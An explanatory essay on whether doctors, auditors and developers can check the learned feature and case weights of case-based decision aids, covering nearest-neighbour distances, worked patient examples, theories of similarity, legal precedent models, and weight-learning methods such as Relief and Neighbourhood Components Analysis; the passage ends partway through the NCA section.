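# Whether people can audit the learned similarity weights of case-based AI decision aids

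## What is a case-based decision aid, and what would auditing one involve?

A case-based decision aid is a computer system that helps someone make a decision by finding similar past cases. For example, a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient might see a handful of similar earlier patients and how they fared, and a fraud analyst might see similar earlier transactions and whether they turned out to be fraudulent. Some aids only show these cases and leave the user to draw a conclusion, while others also calculate a recommendation from them.

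A case-based decision aid compares a new situation, called the query, with past cases. A case is a recorded past situation together with its outcome or the decision someone made on it, and the case base is the store of cases the aid can draw on. A similarity function gives a number for how alike the query and a past case are. The function usually contains weights, which set how much each feature counts, and in many systems an algorithm learns the weights from data. The relying user, the person who uses the output to decide, played no part in choosing the weights. Auditing the aid means running a check that can reveal a wrong weight or similarity judgement and lead to its correction.

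Such aids are already in hospitals. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, offers a feature called Best Care Choices for My Patient that shows doctors how similar patients responded to the treatments they are considering.

### From reminding to the four steps

Case-based reasoning came out of research on human memory. In 1982 Roger Schank, then at Yale, published a theory that people recall earlier episodes during a new one and use them to guide how they handle it. A year later Janet Kolodner, from the same group, described CYRUS, a program that answered questions about the travels and meetings of former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), whose overview *Case-Based Reasoning* set much of the field's vocabulary, consider CYRUS probably the first case-based reasoner. They also describe separate work in law by Edwina Rissland's group at the University of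 Massachusetts, which used precedents to build arguments for both sides of a dispute rather than to find a single answer.

Aamodt and Plaza's first example is a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks earlier, and who reuses that diagnosis and treatment. They add that this works if the important symptoms caused the reminding "and not the patient's hair-color, say". A physician who noticed he was reasoning from hair colour would presumably stop, but software with a badly set weight keeps using it, so someone else has to notice the error.

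Even when a past case is a sensible one to recall, it supplies only a possible answer. Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning*, recount the story behind SWALE, an early program named after a star racehorse that died unexpectedly. One vet immediately thought of an aneurysm, having seen a similar case before. Students at the Yale laboratory thought of the singer Janis Joplin's drug overdose, which they adapted to racing to suggest that performance-enhancing drugs had killed the horse. Their explanation was plausible, but later investigation did not support it.

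Aamodt and Plaza organise the process into a cycle of four steps. Take a doctor with a breathless patient:

1. Retrieve. The system describes the patient by a set of features, searches the case base and picks out the most similar case or cases.
2. Reuse. It carries over what the hospital did in the retrieved case, either as it stands or after adapting it to the differences between the two patients.
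3. Revise. Someone tests the proposed solution, by trying it or by asking an expert to judge it, and repairs it if it fails.
4. Retain. The system stores the new patient, with the confirmed solution, as a case for future use.

General knowledge can support any of the steps. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, stored the causal explanation of each past diagnosis with the symptoms, and before reusing a case it checked whether that explanation also held for the new patient. PROTOS, another early system, prompted the user to explain any feature it did not recognise. Both programs required a reason for each match that a specialist could in principle dispute.

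Many systems now called case-based store each case as only a list of feature values with a class label. Aamodt and Plaza write that they would not call such a list a typical case. They assign systems built on these lists to a narrower branch, instance-based reasoning, which studies automated learning "with no user in the loop" and uses a large number of examples to make up for its lack of background knowledge. Today's learned-weight aids mostly descend from this branch, so an audit would have users check the weights of a technique whose developers did not at first have such users in mind.

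### Predicting from the nearest cases

The standard instance-based method is nearest-neighbour prediction. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, set it out in two stages: find the *k* cases closest to the query, then let those cases determine the answer. Closeness comes from a distance, which in its basic form is

$$d(q, x) = \sum_f w_f \, |q_f - x_f|$$

Here $q_f$ is the query's value on feature $f$, $x_f$ is the past case's value, and $w_f$ is the feature weight, which sets how much a difference in that feature counts. Numerical features are first rescaled to a common range of 0 to 1, because otherwise a feature with a large numerical range would outweigh the others. For a feature with categories, such as blood group, the difference is 0 if the two values match and 1 if they do not.

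The simplest way to combine the answers of the *k* neighbours is a majority vote. Cunningham and Delany also describe weighting votes by closeness, such as by 1 divided by the neighbour's distance, so that a very close case can outweigh several remote ones. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish these nearest-neighbour methods from prototype methods, which compare the query with a small set of learned representative examples instead of the full case base.

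There is a mathematical reason to trust the method. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, under mild assumptions and as the case base grows without limit, copying the single nearest case produces at most twice the lowest error rate that any method could reach. In that limit the nearest case is practically identical to the query, so any positive feature weights would work. But real case bases are finite, so the nearest patient on file may be older or less ill, or may have been in hospital more often, and the feature weights determine which of those differences matter.

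The approach appeals to high-stakes fields mainly because it resembles what their professionals already do, such as physicians recalling patients and lawyers citing precedents. Rudin and colleagues write that a model that emulates human reasoning can explain its decisions in terms people can follow. The approach is also practical, because each solved problem can be used for the next one without anyone rewriting a set of rules.

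*Clinical prediction with localized modeling using similarity-based cohorts* (Cohen, McCall-Junkin and Brunson, 2024) reviews methods that fit a small statistical model to the patients most like the one at hand. It makes the more careful claim that the similarity measure may be complicated, but the user can inspect the retrieved patients directly. This is an advantage over a bare risk score, but a limited one, because the measure selects the patients and a doctor can read every record without learning why it was selected. The review also describes the proposed similarity measures as diverse, contested and rarely compared systematically. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues report a further doubt, raised by several researchers, that the most similar case may not be the most useful one.

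### Two patients and two kinds of weight

To see what the weights do, suppose an aid describes patients by age, oxygen shortfall and past admissions, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The query is a middle-aged patient with a serious oxygen shortfall and few past admissions, at (0.5, 0.8, 0.2). The case base holds Patient A, at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), who went home, and Patient B, at (0.9, 0.8, 0.4), who went to a ward.

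A matches the query exactly on age and past admissions and differs by 0.5 on oxygen. B matches exactly on oxygen and differs by 0.4 on age and 0.2 on past admissions. If each feature has a weight of one third, A's distance is 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.167, and B's is 0.6 ÷ 3, or 0.2. A is nearer, so the advice is to discharge. Changing only the weights, to 0.1 for age, 0.8 for oxygen and 0.1 for past admissions, raises A's distance to 0.4 and lowers B's to 0.06. B is then nearer, so the advice is to admit.

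A smaller change would also flip the advice. If age and past admissions split the remaining weight equally, raising the weight on oxygen from 0.333 to just above 0.375 is enough. Few doctors could say from experience whether the correct weight is above or below 0.375.

A case weight, by contrast, is a number for how much one past case counts in the decision, apart from how similar it is to the query. A developer might want case weights because some records are more typical or more trustworthy than others. Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, build a system that learns both kinds of weight. For each case, the system calculates an activation, which is high when the case is close to the query. It multiplies the activation by the case weight to get the case's contribution, then adds this to the total for the case's class. It predicts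 the class with the largest total.

A case weight can make a more distant case decide the advice. With equal feature weights again, and similarity defined as 1 minus distance, A's similarity is 0.833 and B's is 0.8. If both cases have a weight of 1, A contributes slightly more, and the advice is to send the patient home. If B's case weight is 1.5 instead, B contributes 1.2 against A's 0.833, and the advice is to admit, although A is still the nearer case.

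| Feature weights (age, oxygen, admissions) | Case weights (A, B) | Distances (A, B) | Contributions (A, B) | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1, 1 | 0.167, 0.2 | 0.833, 0.8 | discharge |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.06 | 0.6, 0.94 | admit |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1, 1.5 | 0.167, 0.2 | 0.833, 1.2 | admit |

The last two rows lead to the same advice for unrelated reasons. In one, the aid treats oxygen as the feature that matters, while in the other it gives oxygen no special importance and gives patient B more weight. A doctor who sees only the two records and the word "admit" cannot tell which happened, though the difference will matter for the next patient.

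The effect of a case weight also depends on the rule that turns distance into similarity, so the weight can't be interpreted without knowing the formula. If similarity is 1 minus distance, B overtakes A once its case weight exceeds about 1.04. If similarity is 1 divided by distance, A scores 6 and B scores 5, so B needs a case weight above 1.2.

### Who could check the weights

The developer has full access to the weights, the case base and the training code, which auditors call white-box access. The developer also has time to replay thousands of old queries under different weights and count the errors. But the developer often lacks knowledge of the work. For example, Patient B might have gone to the ward because nobody at home could look after him. None of the three features records this, and a statistician would have no reason to suspect it.

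An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a hired specialist, sees only what the developer or the law allows. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit queries and observe outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the system's internals, such as its weights, and outside-the-box access covers documentation, data and records of how the system was developed. They found that recent audits of the most advanced AI systems had relied mainly on black-box access, and they argue that the other two allow far more scrutiny. A black-box auditor of a case-based medical aid could find roughly where the advice changes by submitting many slightly different patients, while a white-box auditor could read the weights in a minute. Only the documentation would show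 that, for example, every case came from a single hospital.

The user who relies on the aid has the least access and the least time to audit it. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) list who audits AI systems and with what access. They place users at the black-box level, with the role of reporting failures that surface in everyday use. A case-based aid can give users more access than that by showing them the retrieved cases and sometimes the weights. But a doctor using the aid still sees queries one at a time, minutes apart, with other work waiting. A wrong feature weight distorts the whole similarity function and shows up most clearly as a pattern across many queries, which is hard for her to see.

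She has the patient in front of her, though, and years of practice in judging which differences between patients matter. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see all of a complex AI system, and the relying user's knowledge is the hardest for the other two auditors to obtain. She is also the only one of the three who is present before the decision takes effect.

### What the relying user's audit requires

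For the relying user to audit the weights, four conditions have to hold:

1. The weights on display are faithful, meaning that they are the numbers that actually produced the output.
2. The user understands what they mean.
3. The user can detect a wrong one.
4. There is a way to correct it.

Faithfulness can fail without any visible sign. Suppose the aid calculates with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, but a separate program later estimates them as 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and displays those estimates. The displayed weights also make B the nearer case, so the explanation fits the advice, but the doctor is examining numbers the aid did not use. Any post-hoc explanation carries this risk, because it comes after the output, from a method that did not help produce it.

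The weights are harder to understand than they look. A weight of 0.8 on oxygen means that two patients at opposite ends of the oxygen scale are 0.8 apart on oxygen alone. It does not mean that low oxygen counts in favour of admission, because a feature weight has no direction. A patient much healthier than the recorded case is as far from it as one who is sicker by the same amount. The weight also does not mean that oxygen makes up 80 per cent of every comparison. For example, oxygen adds nothing to the distance between the query and patient B, because they have the same value.

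To detect a wrong weight, a person needs something to check it against. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. For example, if an AI system highlights a route through a maze, anyone can trace it and see whether it runs through a wall. A list of feature weights offers no such test, and Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to whether people decide better. They limit this argument to decisions and treat auditing as a separate use of explanations, for which faithfulness may well be valuable. But the same problem arises in auditing, because a doctor can read a faithfully reported weight of 0.33 and have no way of knowing that it should be 0.8.

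The outcomes she observes will often not reveal that the weights are wrong. Take a patient at (0.5, 0.35, 0.2), with only a mild oxygen shortfall. Equal weights and oxygen-heavy weights both make A the nearer case by a wide margin, so both lead to discharge. If discharge is the right decision, she has no reason to notice the wrong weights, and the same may be true for most of her patients. She also needs a standard for judging weights wrong. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that its errors fell unfairly on Black defendants, and the developer replied that it met a different definition of fairness. Which side an audit supports depends on the definition the auditor adopts. For a similarity weight, the standard has to come from some account of which similarities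 matter to the decision.

Correction depends partly on authority. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if they have enough causal power over the system or its effects, suitable knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. The middle two conditions of the audit, understanding and detection, specify the knowledge needed, and correction is a form of causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn in particular about "pseudo-options", controls that seem to influence the system but make no relevant difference. Self-control and intentions depend more on the person and the workplace, and a tired or indifferent doctor could lack either even with a flawless display.

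How much power an overseer needs depends on the task. For a tool that assesses university applications, they suggest, it might be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and forward the problem to the provider. With a medical aid, such an override protects the current patient but leaves the wrong weight in place for the next one, unless the provider acts on the report. The retain step of the original cycle helps only a little more. If the doctor admits the patient against the aid's advice and the system stores the case, later patients who closely resemble this one will match it and get better advice, but the aid will still measure distance with the wrong weight everywhere else in the case base.

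## When are two cases similar in a way that matters for the decision?

To judge that a similarity weight is wrong, a person needs some idea of which similarities should count. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an example in "Seven Strictures on Similarity", a 1972 essay that appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020). Two glasses hold a colourless liquid and a third holds a bright red one, so the first two look most alike. But the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with vegetable dye, so for someone who is thirsty, the first and third are more alike.

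Two cases have decision-relevant similarity when they are alike in ways that affect which decision is right. This differs from overall similarity, because a comparison can be correct without helping someone choose.

### Naming the respects

Goodman shows that counting everything two cases have in common can't replace choosing the respects in which to compare them, because every pair gets the same count. We can treat a property as membership of a group, so that being diabetic means belonging to the group of diabetics, and allow every possible group. If the world contains only Ann, Ben and Carl, then Ann and Ben share exactly two groups, the one with just the two of them and the one with all three. So do the other two pairs. With *n* people, a group that contains a given pair can include or leave out each of the other *n* − 2, so every pair shares exactly $2^{n-2}$ groups.

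Which properties count towards similarity, and how much, depends on who is comparing and why. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport check-in, a bystander may notice shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the owner about destination. Once someone names the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing, because saying that two patients are similar in being diabetic only says that both are diabetic. A doctor who sees a past patient rated "92 per cent similar" therefore learns very little until she knows which features went into the number and how much each counted.

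Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, take this criticism seriously but still defend the concept of similarity. They point out that people usually compare things on many properties at once, and that how people combine those properties also affects the judgement. Comparing many properties is useful because it helps people guess at properties nobody has checked. Someone who meets an unfamiliar snake that looks like a rattlesnake has good reason to keep away before knowing whether it is venomous. A doctor who looks at the records of similar patients makes the same kind of guess about how her own patient will fare.

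They also argue that comparing two things helps to determine the respects in which they are similar. In one experiment, 24 students looked at pairs of drawings and listed what the two shared and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous, such as a shape that could have either three prongs or four. Students tended to describe this shape as three-pronged when it was beside a clearly three-pronged shape, and as four-pronged when it was beside a four-pronged one. On average, 15.75 descriptions of each ambiguous drawing were consistent with the drawing beside it and 4.86 were inconsistent.

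This helps to defend similarity as a psychological concept, but it is a problem for auditing. A doctor who sees her patient's record next to a retrieved case of heart failure might read a vague complaint as a sign of heart failure, and then find the match convincing. This is only a possibility, because the students were comparing drawings. When a drawing's features were unambiguous, students mostly reported how it differed from its neighbour, so the risk is probably greater with a note that a patient "feels unwell" than with an oxygen reading.

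### How people weigh what they compare

The best-known formula for human similarity judgements comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treats each thing as a set of features and scores the similarity of *a* to *b* as

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

Here $A \cap B$ contains the features that *a* and *b* share, $A - B$ those that only *a* has, and $B - A$ those that only *b* has. The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is. The parameters $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much each of the three sets counts, and they can change with the task. Tversky called this the contrast model because it weighs shared features against distinguishing ones.

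Unlike a distance, the score can depend on the direction of the comparison. Suppose a new patient and a long-standing one share four findings, and the new patient has two others while the long-standing patient has five others. Each finding counts as 1, $\theta$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.2. Here $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$ on the assumption that people attend more to the thing they are asking about. The similarity of the new patient to the long-standing one is then 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, while the similarity of the long-standing patient to the new one is 4 − 2.5 − 0.4 = 1.1.

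Tversky tested this with Israeli students and pairs of countries. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated the same 21 pairs in opposite orders, and the average rating was higher when the more prominent country came second. The difference in ratings, though, has not replicated reliably. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, failed to find it in two experiments. In the first, pairs of countries averaged 5.48 in one direction and 5.39 in the other on a nine-point scale. The difference appeared only in a final experiment, in which each person rated both directions.

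Tversky also reported that people's judgments of similarity depend on the other options they are given. He asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14 per cent and Hungary rose to 60 per cent. He argued that Poland made people think of political systems, which Austria shared with Sweden, while Norway made them think of geography.

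But vote-splitting could produce much of the same swing. Norway may have taken votes from Sweden, as Poland had from Hungary. Sweden had 49 per cent in the first version, and Sweden and Norway together had 40 per cent in the second, a far smaller change than the change in Sweden's share alone. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated Tversky's studies of this effect and found an average effect of 4.75 per cent. Once they removed the influence of vote-splitting, they found no sign of a remaining effect.

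The evidence that human similarity judgements shift with direction and context is therefore weaker than the model's fame suggests. Developers also can't treat the contrast model as a standard for correct weights, since Tversky meant his axioms to describe how people judge, not how they should. The formula is still useful for showing what a similarity function leaves out. In it, $\alpha$ sets the penalty for features that the new case, *a*, has and the past case lacks. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding Similarity*, note that GREBE, an early legal reasoning program, ignored such features when it matched cases, which amounts to setting $\alpha$ to zero. A medical aid built that way would not lower a match's score if the new patient were taking a blood thinner and the past patient were not.

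Tversky presented asymmetry as evidence against treating similarity as distance. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky answered in 1986 by keeping distances but letting the feature weights vary. Hahn and Chater give the general form of such a distance between items *i* and *j*:

$$d_{ij} = \left[\sum_m w_m \, |x_{im} - x_{jm}|^r\right]^{1/r}$$

With *r* = 1, this is the weighted distance that nearest-neighbour aids commonly use. Nosofsky had people learn to name semicircles and to sort them into categories. The semicircles varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. A single map of the shapes could account for both tasks if more weight went to whichever feature separated the categories. Hahn and Chater add that changing the weights can also make similarity asymmetric, because a person may attend to different features depending on which item is the subject of the comparison.

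If the right weights depend on the task, an aid with one fixed set suits at most one decision. Oxygen shortfall may deserve most of the weight when a doctor is deciding whether to admit a patient. If the hospital later uses the same aid to decide who needs a home visit after discharge, past admissions may matter more, and the unchanged weights would then be wrong.

### When a weight predicts the outcome

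Nosofsky's participants knew which categories they had to learn, but a decision aid usually has only a record of what happened, so its developer needs some way to get weights from outcomes. Goodman had suggested a related idea, that successful prediction might set the standard for similarity rather than the reverse. He observed that "the future will resemble the past" predicts nothing by itself, because whatever happens next will resemble the past in some way.

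The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Offer Lieberman and David Schmeidler developed a statistical method of this kind in "Empirical Similarity" (2006). They predict the outcome of a new case as an average of past outcomes, with each one weighted by its similarity to the new case:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i s_w(x_i, x)\, y_i}{\sum_i s_w(x_i, x)}$$

Here $x$ describes the new case, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the features and outcome of past case $i$, and $s_w$ is a similarity function with feature weights $w$. The weights are chosen to make the formula fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The similarity function is "empirical" because the data determine it.

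Suppose a lender has records of 100 borrowers who look identical except for their postcode. In the northern district 40 of 50 defaulted, and in the southern district 10 of 50. If postcode has no weight, all the borrowers are equally similar and the formula predicts a default risk of about 0.5 for each. If postcode has a very large weight, only borrowers from the same district count, and the predictions become about 0.8 and 0.2. The average squared error falls from about 0.25 to about 0.16, so the method will give postcode a large weight.

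A learned weight has the advantage that it must fit the record of past cases, unlike a weight that a developer picked by intuition. And when a decision depends on a forecast, whatever improves the forecast looks relevant to the decision.

Now suppose that the northern borrowers defaulted because a factory closed and laid off most of them. A nurse from the same district, who still has her job, applies for a loan. The aid matches her with the factory workers and predicts a high risk. Losing a job is a reason to expect missed payments, but postcode was only a proxy for job loss because the lender had not recorded employment. If someone adds employment to the records, the method may move most of the weight from postcode to employment. Until then, the postcode weight will look accurate on the old data but mislead the lender about the nurse.

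The records can also be skewed. If fraud investigators check claims from the north twice as often as other claims, they will probably find more fraud there even if the true rates are equal. A weight that fits their records well then partly reflects where investigators looked.

Postcode can also stand in for something the decision-maker has no right to use, such as ethnicity. Deleting the forbidden feature doesn't solve this problem, and accuracy figures don't show whether a proxy has replaced it. In *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) predicted reoffending from the data behind the dispute over COMPAS. Their case-based method was 66.3 per cent accurate with race and gender included, and 66.4 per cent accurate without them. The accuracy could be almost unchanged because the two features carried no useful information, or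 because the remaining features carried the same information.

An insurer setting a premium for flood damage still has good reason to use postcode, because a house's flood risk depends partly on its location. The lender and the insurer could estimate the same weight from equally good data, but only the insurer could defend it to the person affected. Predictive success is evidence that a feature is connected to the outcome, but whether the feature is a reason for the decision depends on what the connection is and what the decision-maker is allowed to consider.

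### Comparing cases by their reasons

Law has a long tradition of comparing cases by reasons. Anglo-American courts must decide similar cases similarly, but *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006) points out that this principle does not specify how to determine similarity. It describes HYPO, a 1980s program for trade secret disputes that compared cases along "dimensions", facts that tend to strengthen one side. One dimension was the number of times a company had disclosed its supposed secret, with more disclosures weakening its claim.

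HYPO ranked a precedent higher if it shared more of the new dispute's dimensions. It then built an argument in three steps, citing a precedent for one side, responding for the other and offering a rebuttal. A later program, CATO, used simpler "factors", each favouring one side, and linked them to the legal reasons behind them. This let it explain why a difference between two cases mattered. In a controlled experiment, CATO taught law students the basic skills of arguing from cases as well as an accomplished instructor did.

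Neither program gave its factors numerical weights. Hahn and Chater summarize the reasons Ashley and Rissland gave for this in 1988. A factor's importance depends on the other facts, so a usually minor one may decide a particular case. A number also hides the information a lawyer needs to compare two cases, and fixing it early can rule out a good argument. Finally, lawyers do not reason with such numbers, and an opinion that relied on them would look suspect.

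Hahn and Chater are only partly persuaded, because people may use weights they can't report, and because the influence of context rules out fixed weights but not flexible ones. They suggest separating the search for relevant precedents from the decision. Weights are hard to avoid in the search, but in the decision, settling on final weights "is tantamount to making the decision itself". This seems right, and it makes an aid that only retrieves cases easier to defend than one that also calculates a recommendation. The retrieval aid can still fail to show a useful case, but the user decides what counts in the final decision.

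The philosopher John Horty, partly in work with the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, later gave a precise account of when a precedent binds. In its simplest version, a precedent for one side controls a new case that is at least as strong for that side. Let $P$ be the precedent's factors for the winning side and $C$ its factors for the losing side, and let $P'$ and $C'$ be the same for the new case. The precedent binds if

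$$P \subseteq P' \quad \text{and} \quad C' \subseteq C$$

The new case must have every factor that favoured the winner, and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked.

Imagine a benefits office that once accepted a late claim. The claimant had been in hospital and the office had given her wrong advice, but her claim was also six months late. Two new claims then arrive:

| Case | Factors for accepting | Factors against | Result |
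|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | hospital stay, wrong advice | long delay | accepted |
| First new claim | hospital stay, wrong advice, young children | long delay | office must accept |
| Second new claim | hospital stay, wrong advice, young children | long delay, ignored reminder | office is free to decide |

The first new claim has every reason that outweighed a long delay in the earlier case, and the claimant also has young children, so refusing the claim would contradict the earlier decision. In the second claim, the claimant also ignored a reminder, and the earlier decision does not settle whether the same reasons outweigh that too. The office may still accept the second claim, but it has to judge the new factor itself.

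In Horty's fuller account, the reason given for the earlier decision also matters. Suppose the office had written that the hospital stay alone justified accepting the claim. It would then also have to accept a claim from someone who had been in hospital and was six months late but had received correct advice. Under the simpler rule, the precedent would not cover her claim, because one of the earlier case's favourable factors is missing.

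A caseworker can check a claim that a precedent binds by comparing the two cases' lists of factors and looking for one that is missing or added. She doesn't have to judge whether a weight should be 0.33 or 0.8. But the method often gives no answer, because a single extra opposing factor, however trivial, means the precedent no longer binds.

The method also needs a reasonably consistent case base. Paulino-Passos and Toni report that when another group applied a version of precedential constraint to the COMPAS data, only 8 per cent of the dataset was consistent. Outliers caused the inconsistency. One person with a long criminal record who does not reoffend conflicts with everyone who has a shorter record and is otherwise no higher a risk, but does reoffend. Such conflicts are normal in outcomes because outcomes involve chance. Decisions can be made more consistent, since an appeals body can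 require an office to decide like cases alike. The legal approach therefore suits a store of past decisions better than a store of outcomes, which is what many medical and fraud aids hold.

### Who chooses the factors

Someone still has to write the list of factors, and a poor list can do as much damage as poor weights. Hahn and Chater argue that the better a designer knows which features matter, the less the system needs past cases. Cases would therefore help most where the designer is least able to choose the features.

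How broadly to describe a case is also a choice. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The precedent might cover only snails in bottles, or it might cover unpleasant foreign objects in anything people consume. A later case about worms matches only on the broader reading. Choosing between these readings means deciding what the law is, so a designer who fixes the factors in advance has already made part of that decision.

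A decision can also depend on a feature nobody expected. Hahn and Chater cite the case of a murderer who stood to inherit from his victim. He met every condition in the inheritance rules, but the court still refused him. A list of features drawn from ordinary inheritance disputes would be unlikely to include "killed the deceased". HYPO could not represent a feature outside its fixed dimensions, even one that was obvious to the user.

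One response is to learn the factors from data. Paulino-Passos and Toni do this for AA-CBR, a method that treats past cases as arguments that can attack one another. They first train a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. The training algorithm picks questions that separate the outcomes well, and each question becomes a feature for comparing cases.

A simplified version of their example uses two such features, "aged 21 or under" and "three or fewer past offences". The method starts from a default answer, here that the person will reoffend. A past case with the opposite outcome attacks that default. A more specific case, which has all the first case's features and at least one more, can attack the first case if its outcome differs. The method ignores past cases with any feature that the new person lacks.

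Suppose the records contain a 30-year-old with one past offence who did not reoffend and a 20-year-old with two past offences who did. If a new defendant is 40 and has two past offences, the 20-year-old's case does not apply because the defendant is over 21. The 30-year-old's case then defeats the default, and the method predicts no reoffending. If the defendant is 19 instead, the 20-year-old's case applies and defeats the 30-year-old's case, so the method keeps its default prediction of reoffending.

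On the COMPAS data, with race left out, this method was 66.3 per cent accurate, against 67.5 per cent for ordinary decision trees. Its models were much smaller, averaging 12.6 nodes against 143, although the size of the decision trees varied widely. But its explanation of a single prediction was longer, at 11.9 nodes against 6.2. Paulino-Passos and Toni left tests with users to later work, so they haven't shown that people find the smaller models easier to understand.

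This only partly answers the objection. The algorithm chooses questions because they predict outcomes, so "lives in the northern district" could become a factor as easily as postcode could gain a large weight. It also could not learn about the murderous heir from records that contain no such case. But its factors are short statements about people, and a caseworker can more easily say what is wrong with "lives in the northern district" than with a weight of 0.41.

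### A working definition

These accounts suggest a definition that someone relying on the aid could apply. For a given decision, a past case is relevantly similar to a new one to the extent that they share the features that are reasons for or against the available options, and no difference between them is a reason to decide differently.

To test a feature, the user can imagine changing only that feature and ask whether the right decision could change. If the nurse moved across the district boundary and kept her job, income and debts, her ability to repay would be the same, so her postcode fails the test. If the insurer's customer had the same house on higher ground, the flood risk would fall, so location passes. A feature that fails may still be useful as a stand-in for a fact the lender can't find out, such as employment. Someone should then be able to say what it stands in for, and the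 lender should set it aside on learning the real fact. If it stands in for something the lender may not consider, it should have no weight.

A doctor can use the test to recognize a bad match that the aid scores as close. For example, if the hospital admitted the retrieved patient only because he had nobody at home, and her own patient has family to help, the earlier admission is a poor guide, even if the aid calculates a distance of zero between the two patients. She can't use the test to decide whether oxygen should have a weight of 0.7 or 0.8.

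## How are the weights learned, and what does each number mean?

A learning algorithm gives oxygen a weight of 0.7 rather than 0.8 if 0.7 fits the recorded outcomes better. Methods differ in how they measure the fit and in what numbers they produce. Some produce one weight for each named feature, which a doctor could read. Others produce only a score for each past case, without showing how a neural network or a few hundred decision trees computed it.

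### From hand-set weights to learned ones

Giving every feature the same weight lets useless features do harm. Wettschereck, Aha and Mohri point out in *A Review and Empirical Evaluation of Feature Weighting Methods* (1997) that irrelevant, redundant and noisy features then affect the distance as much as any others. If a hospital added each patient's locker number to the records, it would count as much as oxygen shortfall. Doctors can rarely supply exact weights from experience, so researchers looked for ways to learn them from the records.

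Kira and Rendell's Relief, from 1992, is one of the simplest. It picks a past case *x* at random and finds the most similar case with the same outcome, *p*, and the most similar case with a different outcome, *n*. It then updates the weight of each feature:

$$w_f \leftarrow w_f - |x_f - p_f| + |x_f - n_f|$$

Suppose Relief picks a ward patient with an age of 0.5 and an oxygen shortfall of 0.8. The nearest other ward patient has values of 0.9 and 0.7, and the nearest discharged patient has values of 0.5 and 0.3. The weight on oxygen rises by 0.4 (−0.1 + 0.5) because oxygen is similar in the two ward patients and different in the discharged one. The weight on age falls by 0.4 because age differs between the two ward patients but is the same in the first ward patient and the discharged one. After many such updates, the features that separate the outcomes have the largest weights. The original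 Relief then turned each weight into 1 to keep the feature or 0 to drop it.

Wettschereck and colleagues compared methods that adjust the weights based on how good the resulting predictions are with methods that calculate them by a preset rule. The methods that used feedback from predictions worked better when features interacted and generally needed less data to find good weights. Graded weights also tended to work better than keeping or dropping features when some features were useful but less important than others.

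They also note that methods that update the weights in a single pass through the records are sensitive to the order of the records. A hospital that sorted the same patients by surname instead of admission date could end up with different weights. The difference would have no medical cause, and a doctor looking at either set of weights could not detect it.

### Learning a whole distance

The obvious goal for a learning algorithm is to correctly predict as many past cases as possible, each from the others. But the number of correct predictions rarely shows which way to adjust the weights, because it changes only in jumps, when a nearest neighbour switches, and a small change to a weight usually leaves every nearest neighbour the same.

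Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues, in *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, solved this in 2004 by making the choice of neighbour random. Each case *i* copies the outcome of another case *j* with a probability that falls as the distance between them grows:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

Suppose a ward patient has only two possible neighbours, another ward patient at a distance of 1 and a discharged patient at a distance of 2. She copies the correct outcome with a probability of 0.73. If new weights change the distances to 0.5 and 3, the probability rises to 0.92. Neighbourhood Components Analysis (NCA) searches for the distance that maximises the sum of these probabilities over all the cases, which is the expected number of correct predictions. The search can stop at a solution that is better only than similar ones, so the result may depend on the starting point.

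In its restricted form, NCA learns one weight per feature. The full form also learns a weight for each pair of features. For two features, with signed differences $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ between the past case and the query, the distance is

$$d = w_1\Delta_1^2 + w_2\Delta_2^2 + 2w_{12}\Delta_1\Delta_2$$

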